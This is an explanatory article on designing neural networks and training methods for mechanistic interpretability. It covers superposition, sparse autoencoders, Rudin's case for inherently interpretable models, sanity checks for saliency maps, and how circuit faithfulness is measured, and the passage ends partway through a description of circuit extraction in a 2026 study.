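# Designing neural architectures and training methods for mechanistic interpretability

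## Why change the network instead of the tools that study it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining the numbers inside the network as well as the outputs themselves. Most of this work starts after a network has been trained to perform well. A smaller line of research changes the architecture (the network's parts and how they connect) or the training so that the finished network is easier to analyze. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "interpretability-by-design" in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers usually study the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

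### Inside a transformer language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if the probability was one tenth. When a design makes a network more readable but less capable, researchers often report the drop in capability as a rise in loss.

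*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the inside of the model in terms that much later work has adopted. A table of learned vectors, the embedding, turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that is hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score per possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

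The network alternates between two types of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several heads that run in parallel, and at every position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with an earlier position's key determines how much weight the earlier position's value gets. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a head could match the query at "it" with the key at "cat" and so move information about the cat to the position of "it".

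MLP layers (the name is short for multi-layer perceptron) process each position by itself. If h is the residual stream at that position, the layer's output is

W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ is a matrix that expands h into a hidden layer, typically four times as wide as the stream, and W₂ maps the result back to the original width. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. Between the two multiplications, the activation function σ acts on each hidden number separately. The simplest common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The hidden units after σ are the neurons.

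The entries of W₁, W₂ and the other matrices are the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables. A line of code means little to someone who does not know what its variables hold. Researchers had avoided this problem in small transformers without MLP layers by rewriting the equations to eliminate the intermediate activations. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer prevents this, so understanding the layer requires finding out what its neurons represent.

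### Features, and why they share neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as "this text is inside a quotation". Networks would be easier to study if each neuron represented one feature. Researchers have found some neurons like this, called monosemantic neurons, especially in vision networks. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One that Elhage and colleagues describe responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. The simpler explanation is that the network uses one neuron for unrelated features, though these inputs may share a deeper property that nobody has noticed.

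The leading explanation is superposition: the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share overlapping directions. A small example shows how this can work at all. Take three features and only two numbers to store them in. Give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the three arrows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

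- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input as the sum of the arrows of the features that are present. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored pair with that feature's arrow, then applying ReLU.

| Features present | Stored pair | Readout before ReLU | Readout after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
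| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 entries in the top row are interference. Feature 1 changes the readout of its neighbours because their arrows are not perpendicular to its own. When only feature 1 is present, this interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the readout is perfect. When two features are present, both come back at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel and the input is lost.

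Superposition works better than dropping a feature when features are rare, because they then seldom occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and measure each scheme by its expected squared error. The alternative to the triangle is to give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and drop feature 3, always guessing its average value. At p = 1%, the triangle's error is about 0.00015, roughly 65 times smaller than the alternative's 0.0099. At p = 50%, the triangle's error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the alternative.

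Networks learn such arrangements on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress 20 artificial features of unequal importance into 5 dimensions and then recover them. A linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when the features were always present. As the features became rarer, the ReLU network represented more of them, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other geometric shapes. For three equally important, equally rare features in two dimensions, the best shape is the triangle above.

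Superposition has been established only in toy networks. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### When it makes sense to look at single neurons

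In the triangle example, the two stored numbers have no meaning of their own, because rotating all three arrows by the same angle leaves every readout unchanged. Such a space has no privileged basis, meaning that the network's operations don't single out any particular set of coordinates. In theory the residual stream has none either, because every layer interacts with it through matrix multiplication and addition. One could rotate the stream and undo the rotation in the neighbouring matrices without changing the model's behaviour, so there would be no reason to expect its 57th coordinate to mean anything.

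An elementwise activation function changes this. Applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU sets negative values to zero only along the coordinate axes. The axes of an MLP layer's hidden space therefore matter to the computation, and there is a reason for features to line up with them.

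A ReLU doesn't guarantee that each neuron will represent a single feature, though. When Elhage and colleagues put one on the hidden layer of their toy networks, many neurons did represent a single feature, but the share of polysemantic neurons grew as features became rarer. The effect persisted when the network had to compute absolute values. With 40 neurons and 100 sufficiently rare inputs, it approximated the absolute values of more than 40 inputs.

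The theory also fails in places. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), an article in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream have special significance in practice. The article tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Training can therefore privilege a basis even when the architecture does not.

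### Circuits, ablation and sparse autoencoders

Explaining a network requires knowing how its parts work together, as well as what they stand for. A circuit is a set of network parts and their connections that together carry out one behaviour. The best-known example in language models is a pair of attention heads in different layers that continues repeated patterns. If "Barack Obama" occurred earlier in the text, the pair raises the probability of "Obama" after the next "Barack".

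Researchers test whether part of a network matters for a behaviour by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over many inputs (mean ablation). They let the rest of the network run as usual and measure how far performance on the behaviour falls. Ablating a circuit should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything outside the circuit should leave the behaviour mostly intact. Faithfulness is how far a circuit reflects what the original network computes, not merely its output on the test examples.

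The main tool for finding features in a trained network is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained to rewrite the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has several times more directions than the activations have dimensions. Many of these directions are far easier to interpret than single neurons, but Barez and colleagues list many problems with the method. The reconstruction is only approximate. Often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers train the same autoencoder from another random start. A general feature such as "starts with S" can fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature has absorbed that case. And a dictionary of features does not explain how the model computes one feature from another. Superposition also makes this harder to work out, because overlapping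 features have weights between them that reflect the overlap and serve no purpose in the computation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these "interference weights" as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to an account of the whole model.

### The reverse engineer as hardware designer

All of this takes the network as given, but researchers can also change it. As Elhage and colleagues write in the *Softmax Linear Units* paper, "we aren't just the reverse engineers – we're also the hardware designers." A program can be easier to decipher if it runs on a processor with special instructions for its task. Likewise, many architectures may perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. If so, researchers can look for the more interpretable ones and argue for their adoption.

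The most important requirement in this proposal is that the network perform as well as an ordinary one. If performance didn't matter, one could simply replace the network with a linear regression, as the same paper points out. And a company that spends millions of dollars on training a model is unlikely to spend millions more to get the same capability in a more readable form. Elhage and colleagues still expected that understanding such a network would take reverse engineering, but that the effort would be worthwhile. Even if every neuron in a large model had a clear meaning, somebody would still have to work out how millions of them fit together.

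### Why legibility should have a price

If superposition is real, networks use it because it improves their performance. Language contains an enormous number of rare features. Models store information about people of modest fame who appear in perhaps fewer than one in a million tokens, and interference hardly matters for features that rare. By sharing neurons among features, a network can do the work of a considerably larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. If sharing is prevented and the number of neurons stays fixed, the network should perform like a smaller one. Elhage and colleagues concluded in *Toy Models of Superposition* that getting rid of superposition may be fairly achievable but would greatly reduce performance. This fits their earlier observation that their first activation function designed for legibility, before they modified it, made networks perform as if they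 were 30–50% smaller.

The prediction is weaker than it looks, partly for reasons given in the same paper. It assumes a fixed number of neurons, but developers pay for computation. An ordinary MLP layer does the same arithmetic for a neuron whether or not it is active, so a rarely used neuron wastes computation and sharing makes sense. If the hardware could skip inactive neurons, splitting a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones would take almost no extra computation, and superposition would lose most of its advantage. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this by dividing their neurons into blocks and running only a few blocks per token.

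A small reduction in superposition should also barely increase the loss in any network, because training pushes the amount of superposition towards a point where the loss curve is flat. And to the extent that polysemantic neurons arise for the reasons Lecomte and colleagues found, which don't involve a shortage of neurons, removing them need not increase the loss at all. The argument is still a good reason to expect that removing all superposition from a standard transformer would increase its loss. Experiments are needed to find out by how much, and whether another architecture can avoid the increase.

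Researchers have tried a range of designs:

- Choose an activation function or a training penalty that leaves only a few neurons active on any one input.
- Split the MLP layers into many small experts, so that each can specialise in a narrow kind of text.
- Simplify or remove the normalization layers, which rescale activations and complicate the tracing of each part's contribution.
- Set most of the weights to exactly zero, so that each neuron has few connections and circuits stay small.
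- Replace the MLP layer with one whose function researchers can work out from its weights alone.
- Send information through discrete codes, concepts with human names, or steps that translate into a readable program.
- Train the network so that it divides into separate modules with little traffic between them.
- Leave the original network as it is and train a more interpretable one to stand in for it.

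## Models that are interpretable as built and models explained afterwards

Researchers call at least three kinds of model "interpretable by design". An argument that holds for one kind can fail for another, so it helps to have an example of each.

### A rule list, labelled parts, and a network that is easier to take apart

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a complete model that predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years:

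1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS learned these rules from data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

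(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule gets in only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Anyone can apply the result by hand. The model predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, and he can see that his clean record made no difference.

Other models are too big to follow all at once but consist of parts with stated meanings. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) classifies the rows of a table with a mixture of small decision trees and simple geometric boundaries. A gating function sets each component's weight for a given row, so one can inspect the components and see which of them handled that row. The paper reports accuracy competitive with random forests, a standard method that combines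 many decision trees.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly design a third sort: networks that nobody can read on sight but that are easier to reverse-engineer than ordinary ones.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of transparency that partly match these examples. A model is simulatable if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third meaning, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but deep learning offers no such guarantee.

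No family of models has these properties automatically. A list of thousands of rules isn't simulatable, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep decision tree. It also matters whether one wants to follow the whole model or a single prediction. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 endpoints takes only ten yes-or-no questions to apply, so a person can check any one prediction without understanding the whole tree. A person can't work through even one prediction of a language model. A dense model with 8 billion weights uses nearly all of them for every token, so computing one token by hand would take about 250 years at one multiplication per second.

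Linear models are less decomposable than they seem, because the coefficient that appears to show how strongly an input is associated with the outcome also depends on which other inputs the model includes. Lipton notes that the coefficient of vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. If older people are more likely to get vaccinated and also more vulnerable to flu, vaccination can appear to increase flu risk in a model that omits age.

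### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to deploying a model that nobody understands and then building another one to explain it. She is mainly concerned with decisions such as bail and medical treatment, where errors can do serious harm. She argues that if an explanation were completely faithful to the model, it would equal the model, and the original would be unnecessary. Any explanation of a black box must therefore differ from it somewhere, and will sometimes mislead people who trust it. This might be acceptable if the black box were more accurate, but she argues that for many problems an interpretable model is just as accurate, so people should use that instead.

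The opening step depends on what counts as an explanation. Rudin means a separate model that reproduces most of the black box's predictions. Her definition doesn't cover true statements about part of a model's behaviour, which can be faithful to the model without reproducing its predictions. For example, Rudin herself reports that COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this.

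A complete explanation can also be useful even when it equals the model. Well-commented source code, for example, computes the same function as the compiled program and is far easier to read. Rudin anticipates this point and writes that if such an explanation exists, the original model was interpretable. That is a fair definition, but for a trained neural network, someone would still have to find the explanation by analyzing the network after training.

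### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

The claim that explanations mislead is stronger, and Rudin's best illustration comes from predicting rearrest. Suppose a model predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and has no access to race. In the data, criminal history correlates with race. To keep the arithmetic easy, take 200 invented people and an unrealistically strong correlation:

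| | More than three priors | Three or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 10 |
| Group B | 10 | 90 |

The rule "predict arrest if the person belongs to group A" agrees with the model on 180 of the 200 people, or 90%. But it gives the wrong reason for those 180 predictions, because the model did not use race in any of them. Even if the correlation were perfect and the rule always agreed with the model, it would still be wrong about how the model works.

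Intervening on the group shows how the model and the rule differ. If we change the group of someone in group A with five prior offences but keep their record the same, the rule's prediction flips and the model's doesn't.

Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. It built a linear model of the scores that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through those correlations. If so, the race term may just have compensated for the linear model's failure to capture how age and criminal history enter the score. (Whether COMPAS is fair is a separate question, since a score can disadvantage a group without using race as an input.)

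Outsiders can't easily run the intervention that would settle this, because the COMPAS formula is a trade secret. According to Rudin, the documentation indicates that the model would be interpretable if its owner published it. The case is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. By contrast, researchers who have a neural network's weights can change any input or activation and observe the effect.

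### Saliency maps and networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered for an image classifier's decision. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Rudin gives the example of a husky photo whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. At best, such a map shows which region matters but not how the network uses it.

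In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the training set but did no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

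Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it backpropagates through each ReLU, produced nearly the same map for a fully random network as for the trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple algorithm that uses no training or classifier.

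Some other methods multiply the gradient by the input, which can produce visually misleading maps. For the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), which depends only on the weights. Multiplying by the input gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), which is zero wherever the input is zero, whatever the weights are. On a handwritten digit with a black background, the map therefore traces the digit even if the network is random. Adebayo and colleagues found that the signed values of such maps lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, yet the maps still looked convincing.

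*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a method passes these tests depends on the images used. In tasks where each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed a modified test. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless on every task. A pass is also weak evidence that a method is accurate, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still misdescribe its computation.

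Julius Adebayo is also the last author of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which restates the dispute and extends the complaint to the tools of mechanistic interpretability. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. A feature from a sparse autoencoder may help reconstruct the activations without being a causal unit of the computation. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) raises similar objections but grants that causal interventions partly answer them.

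Ablations help because they test the original network. If removing a neuron destroys a behaviour, that result doesn't depend on how well a second model imitates the original. The researcher can still misdescribe what the neuron does or test too few inputs.

Lipton makes a more practical case for explaining models afterwards. Doing so doesn't reduce predictive performance, and an explanation can be useful without revealing the mechanism, as when a diagnostic model points a doctor to similar past cases. Lipton also warns that an explanation optimized to satisfy people may be plausible but false. People give such explanations too, as when colleges disguise discrimination by attributing admissions decisions to "leadership."

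### Whether accuracy has to suffer

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her theoretical argument uses the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a class of models F, a loss L and a tolerance ε, it contains every model that does almost as well as the best one, f*:

{ f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

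Many models often fit a finite dataset about equally well but predict differently on individual cases. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains functions that simpler functions approximate well, so it can contain those simpler functions too. Simple, accurate models are therefore plausible but not guaranteed, because every model in a large set could be complicated. Researchers have to check each problem to see whether a simple one exists.

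For tables with meaningful columns, there is good evidence that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes. On the Broward County data, the rule list above has similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. With that many factors, if people mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain an error. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models were just as accurate, and one from Rudin's group won a prize. Rudin was still using the example at an INFORMS conference in 2026 (INFORMS, 2026).

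Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in accuracy on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the models helped the team find problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved performance significantly.

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, Rudin distinguishes tabular data from "raw" data problems such as language generation, which she says benefit from very complex models. She told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", and in an interview with Gulan (2026) she called natural language processing the toughest frontier.

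A rule list short enough for a person to follow could not hold all the rare facts that help a language model predict text. Many different language models may predict text about equally well, but presumably all of them are large.

That rules out following the whole model, but parts of it can still be labelled. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing patches of a photo with prototypical patches from the training images, such as a sparrow's throat, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it came from. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, route a language model's predictions through named concepts, and report a small loss in performance that doesn't grow with scale. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) had concluded seven months earlier that models with such constraints typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex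 tasks. The Guide Labs results are evidence against that conclusion, but they come from the company that built the model.

In both designs, the readable part is near the end. A deep network still computes the similarities or concept scores, and finding out how takes the same kind of analysis as before.

### Networks that still need explaining

Elhage and colleagues "do not aim for the resulting model to be interpretable in any immediate way". They contrast their approach with readable rule systems and with networks whose output can only move in one direction as a given input rises.

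This approach requires only a complicated model that is easier to analyze, and Elhage and colleagues offer their own results as evidence that this is possible. It doesn't require a simple model that matches a complicated one, which is the hardest claim to defend for language. A weaker form of the Rashomon argument is also enough here. If many networks fit the data about equally well, it would be surprising if they were all equally hard to read.

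Explanations can still be misleading, because someone has to interpret the neurons and can get them wrong, just as in an ordinary network. A design could even make this problem worse by making some features easier to see while hiding others. Elhage and colleagues suspect that their design does this, and warn that it could lead people to believe wrongly that they have understood everything.

Researchers can't confirm that a network is easier to reverse-engineer just by reading it, as they could with a short rule list. Lipton asks that every claim of interpretability specify a definition, and that explanations made afterwards state a clear objective and give evidence of meeting it. To test the claim that a network is easier to reverse-engineer, researchers have to run the same analysis on it and on an ordinary network, and compare how much of each network they can explain.

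## What "more interpretable" means and how it is measured

Claims that one network is more interpretable than another usually rest on one of five measurements: how people judge its neurons, how well a language model can describe them, how small its circuits are, how well the findings match an answer known in advance, or how well the explanation predicts what the network does. A network can do well on one measurement and badly on another.

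### Describing single neurons

To judge a neuron by hand, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most and asks a rater whether they have anything in common. The rater should see neurons from the new network and an ordinary one in random order, without knowing which network each came from, because people who hope a design works may be quicker to see patterns in its neurons. Elhage and colleagues used human ratings to test their softmax linear units.

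Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether raters agree, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters because two raters who each call 90% of neurons "clear" at random will agree on 82% of them, but κ will be zero.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on Python code, which makes up 0.1% of tokens, and 3 on legal text, which makes up 5%. Its top twenty examples are all Python, so raters call it a Python neuron. But if its effect on later layers is proportional to its activation, 94% of that effect comes from legal text. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations would reveal the neuron's response to legal text.

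The auto-interpretation score replaces the human rater with a language model, so researchers can score thousands of neurons. One model reads passages with the neuron's activations marked and writes a description, such as "names of rivers". A model given only the description then predicts the neuron's activations on new passages. The score is typically the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

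This score depends heavily on which passages the researchers choose. Suppose a neuron is active on one token in every 1,000, and its description fits that token and nine others in the same 1,000. The description would be right more than 99% of the time in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, but in ordinary text the neuron would be inactive on nine out of ten tokens that fit the description.

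Even with a perfect description of when the neuron is active, we would still not know whether or how it affects the output.

### Tasks with a known answer

For a network trained only on lists of chess moves, researchers can compute the true position after each move and check whether a feature is active exactly when, say, a white knight is on f3. This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it covers only the properties that researchers thought to check. A network that represented pieces as "mine" and "my opponent's" might score badly on tests for "white" and "black" even if all its features had clear meanings.

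Researchers can also write a program and compile it into a transformer's weights. They then know the mechanism as well as the right answers, and can check whether an analysis recovers that mechanism. But a method that works on compiled weights may fail on messier trained weights.

### The smallest circuit that does the task

Circuit size measures how interpretable a whole computation is. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used it to compare ordinary networks with ones in which most weights are zero. They wrote 20 simple tasks involving Python code, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

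Their pruning algorithm attaches an on/off switch to every node, meaning every neuron, every attention channel, and every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off mean-ablates it, which fixes its activation at its average value. The algorithm adjusts the switches by gradient descent to minimize a weighted sum of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Gao and colleagues count the edges in the resulting circuit, which are the nonzero weights between its nodes, and take the geometric mean over the tasks so that one huge circuit can't dominate the result. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an arithmetic mean of 505.

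The measured circuit size is only an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller circuit. When Gao and colleagues chose nodes by a simpler attribution method, they got much larger circuits from the same network. A design could therefore score well because it suits the pruning algorithm. To reduce this risk, Gao and colleagues tuned the algorithm separately for every combination of network and task.

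A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues use circuit size as a proxy for interpretability. They also interpreted the circuits for three tasks by hand, which took about a day of work per task.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The two ablation tests for a circuit check whether it is sufficient (it can do the task alone) and necessary (the task fails without it). Barez and colleagues turn both into scores:

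- sufficiency = performance with everything outside the circuit ablated / performance of the intact network
- necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated / performance of the intact network)

If the intact network gets 96% of cases right, the circuit alone gets 90%, and the network without the circuit gets 12%, sufficiency is 0.94 and necessity is 0.88. These scores need a baseline because guessing gets half the cases right on a task with two possible answers, so even an empty circuit would have a sufficiency of at least 0.5.

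A component can also easily pass a test of necessity because the network needs it for everything. Barez and colleagues therefore add a specificity score, which divides an ablation's effect on the target behaviour by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation damages the target and each of four controls equally, its specificity is 0.2.

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. A component can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it, because networks often have backup pathways.

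But even a perfect score on both tests doesn't show that the circuit is the network's original mechanism. Consider an invented network that chooses between "are" and "is" after phrases like "the keys to the cabinets". It adds up the outputs of three parts and picks "are" if the total is positive:

- A gives +1 if the last noun is plural and −1 if it is singular.
- B gives +6 if the subject is plural and −6 if it is singular.
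- C gives −6 if the last noun is plural and +6 if it is singular.

| Phrase | A | B | C | Whole network | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the keys to the cabinets | +1 | +6 | −6 | +1 | +1 |
| the key to the cabinet | −1 | −6 | +6 | −1 | −1 |
| the keys to the cabinet | −1 | +6 | +6 | +11 | −1 |
| the key to the cabinets | +1 | −6 | −6 | −11 | +1 |

Suppose the researchers test only phrases like those in the top two rows, where both nouns have the same number. B and C cancel, so ablating both leaves the output unchanged, and A is sufficient. Ablating A leaves a total of zero, so A is also necessary. The researchers conclude that the network copies the number of the last noun, but the subject actually decides the answer, and the last noun's net effect favors the opposite of its own number. The bottom two rows show the mistake, because there the network is right and A alone is wrong.

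B passes both tests too. On the same phrases, the model answers correctly with B alone and incorrectly without it. So two circuits that share no parts and have contradictory explanations can both be sufficient and necessary.

A pruning algorithm can easily find such cancellations because it searches for any combination of nodes that gives the right output, and even 50 nodes have about 10¹⁵ possible subsets. Gao and colleagues argue that ablation to the mean is unlikely to make a network look more interpretable than it is, because it should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That may be true of a typical set of nodes, but the algorithm selects sets that perform well after ablation. A later replication found small, readable circuits that misdescribed the network.

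### Stricter tests

The explanation "only A matters" implies that removing B, C or both changes nothing. For "the keys to the cabinets", the total is 1 with both present and 1 with both ablated, but it is −5 with only B ablated and 7 with only C ablated. Ablating random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts would reveal this about half the time.

An adversary that searches for the most damaging subset would find B. Adversarial tests can be too harsh, though. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add or subtract 0.01, roughly at random. An adversary that ablates only the roughly 500 positive ones shifts the total by about 5, enough to make a correct explanation fail the test. One remedy is to make the adversary choose a single subset for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit the noise in each input.

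Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that replaces activations with ones from other inputs. Gao and colleagues describe two requirements:

- Values that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable. If a neuron is supposed to exceed some threshold exactly when a variable holds a string, then swapping one value above the threshold for another must not affect performance.
- Any value that an irrelevant node takes in the training data must be an acceptable substitute for its current one.

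To scrub the explanation "only A matters", we draw new values for B and C from separate random phrases. Each is +6 or −6 with equal probability, so with A at +1 the total comes out as 13, 1, 1 or −11. A quarter of the answers are wrong, so the explanation fails. (If we took both values from one phrase of the kind in the top two rows, they would cancel again.)

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. The circuits met the interchangeability requirement on some tasks but not others, and in early experiments the requirement for irrelevant nodes was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

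They still prefer mean ablation to another common test, activation patching, which swaps activations between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, the network must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name unchanged and misses the part of the circuit that carries it to the end of the prompt.

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict surprising behavior. Gao and colleagues found that one network determines how many brackets to close by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so k open brackets among n tokens give a signal proportional to k/n. Two open brackets among 200 tokens therefore give a weaker signal than one among 20. This means the network should mistake a very long nested list for a flat one, and unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make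 it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Tests with such inputs produced both errors.

The attack with long lists also fooled ordinary networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse networks. Since other networks may fail on long lists for other reasons, the failure alone is weak evidence for this particular mechanism. The errors also tracked the strength of the signal that the explanation had identified, which is stronger evidence for the mechanism.

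Barez and colleagues suggest a version of this test in which people who did not carry out the analysis see the explanation and then predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. The score is their accuracy minus that of people who make the same predictions without the explanation.

### Random networks

Pruning can succeed even if the network has learned nothing. Researchers have found masks that perform well on image tasks in networks with random weights. Circuits found by pruning therefore have a problem similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues found with saliency maps.

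Circuits found in trained networks may still be genuine, but researchers should run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and compare the circuit sizes. If the trained network needs 30 nodes and the untrained one needs 3,000, training presumably accounts for most of the difference. If they need 30 and 40, the result mainly reflects the power of the search.

The same control is useful for neurons. An early neuron in a random network will respond most to whichever tokens happen to match its weights, and a language model may easily describe a short list of tokens. A high auto-interpretation score for such a neuron would show only that the neuron is easy to describe.

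A control that takes less compute is to compare the circuit with random sets of components of the same size from the same trained network. This shows whether the choice of components matters, but not whether the search could have found an equally good set in an untrained network.

### How much the method affects the result

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, showed this by varying the test while keeping the circuit fixed. Replacing activations with ones from other prompts gave systematically lower faithfulness than replacing them with an average, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes rather than edges. Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the average. They conclude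 that the choice of ablation partly determines what algorithm the circuit has to perform, so researchers using another method might have found a different circuit.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied the problem in transformers with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four tasks needed a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and q, and five required combining rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". The networks were dense or had 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their weights set to zero, with three training runs at each sparsity level. They were trained first with supervised learning, then with reinforcement learning on the tasks that combined rules.

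They extracted three kinds of circuit:

- a core circuit of neurons and attention outputs that preserves the right answers
- a wider graph that also includes the components that read, write and route information
- a pruned graph, which is the smallest one tested that stays within a fixed loss

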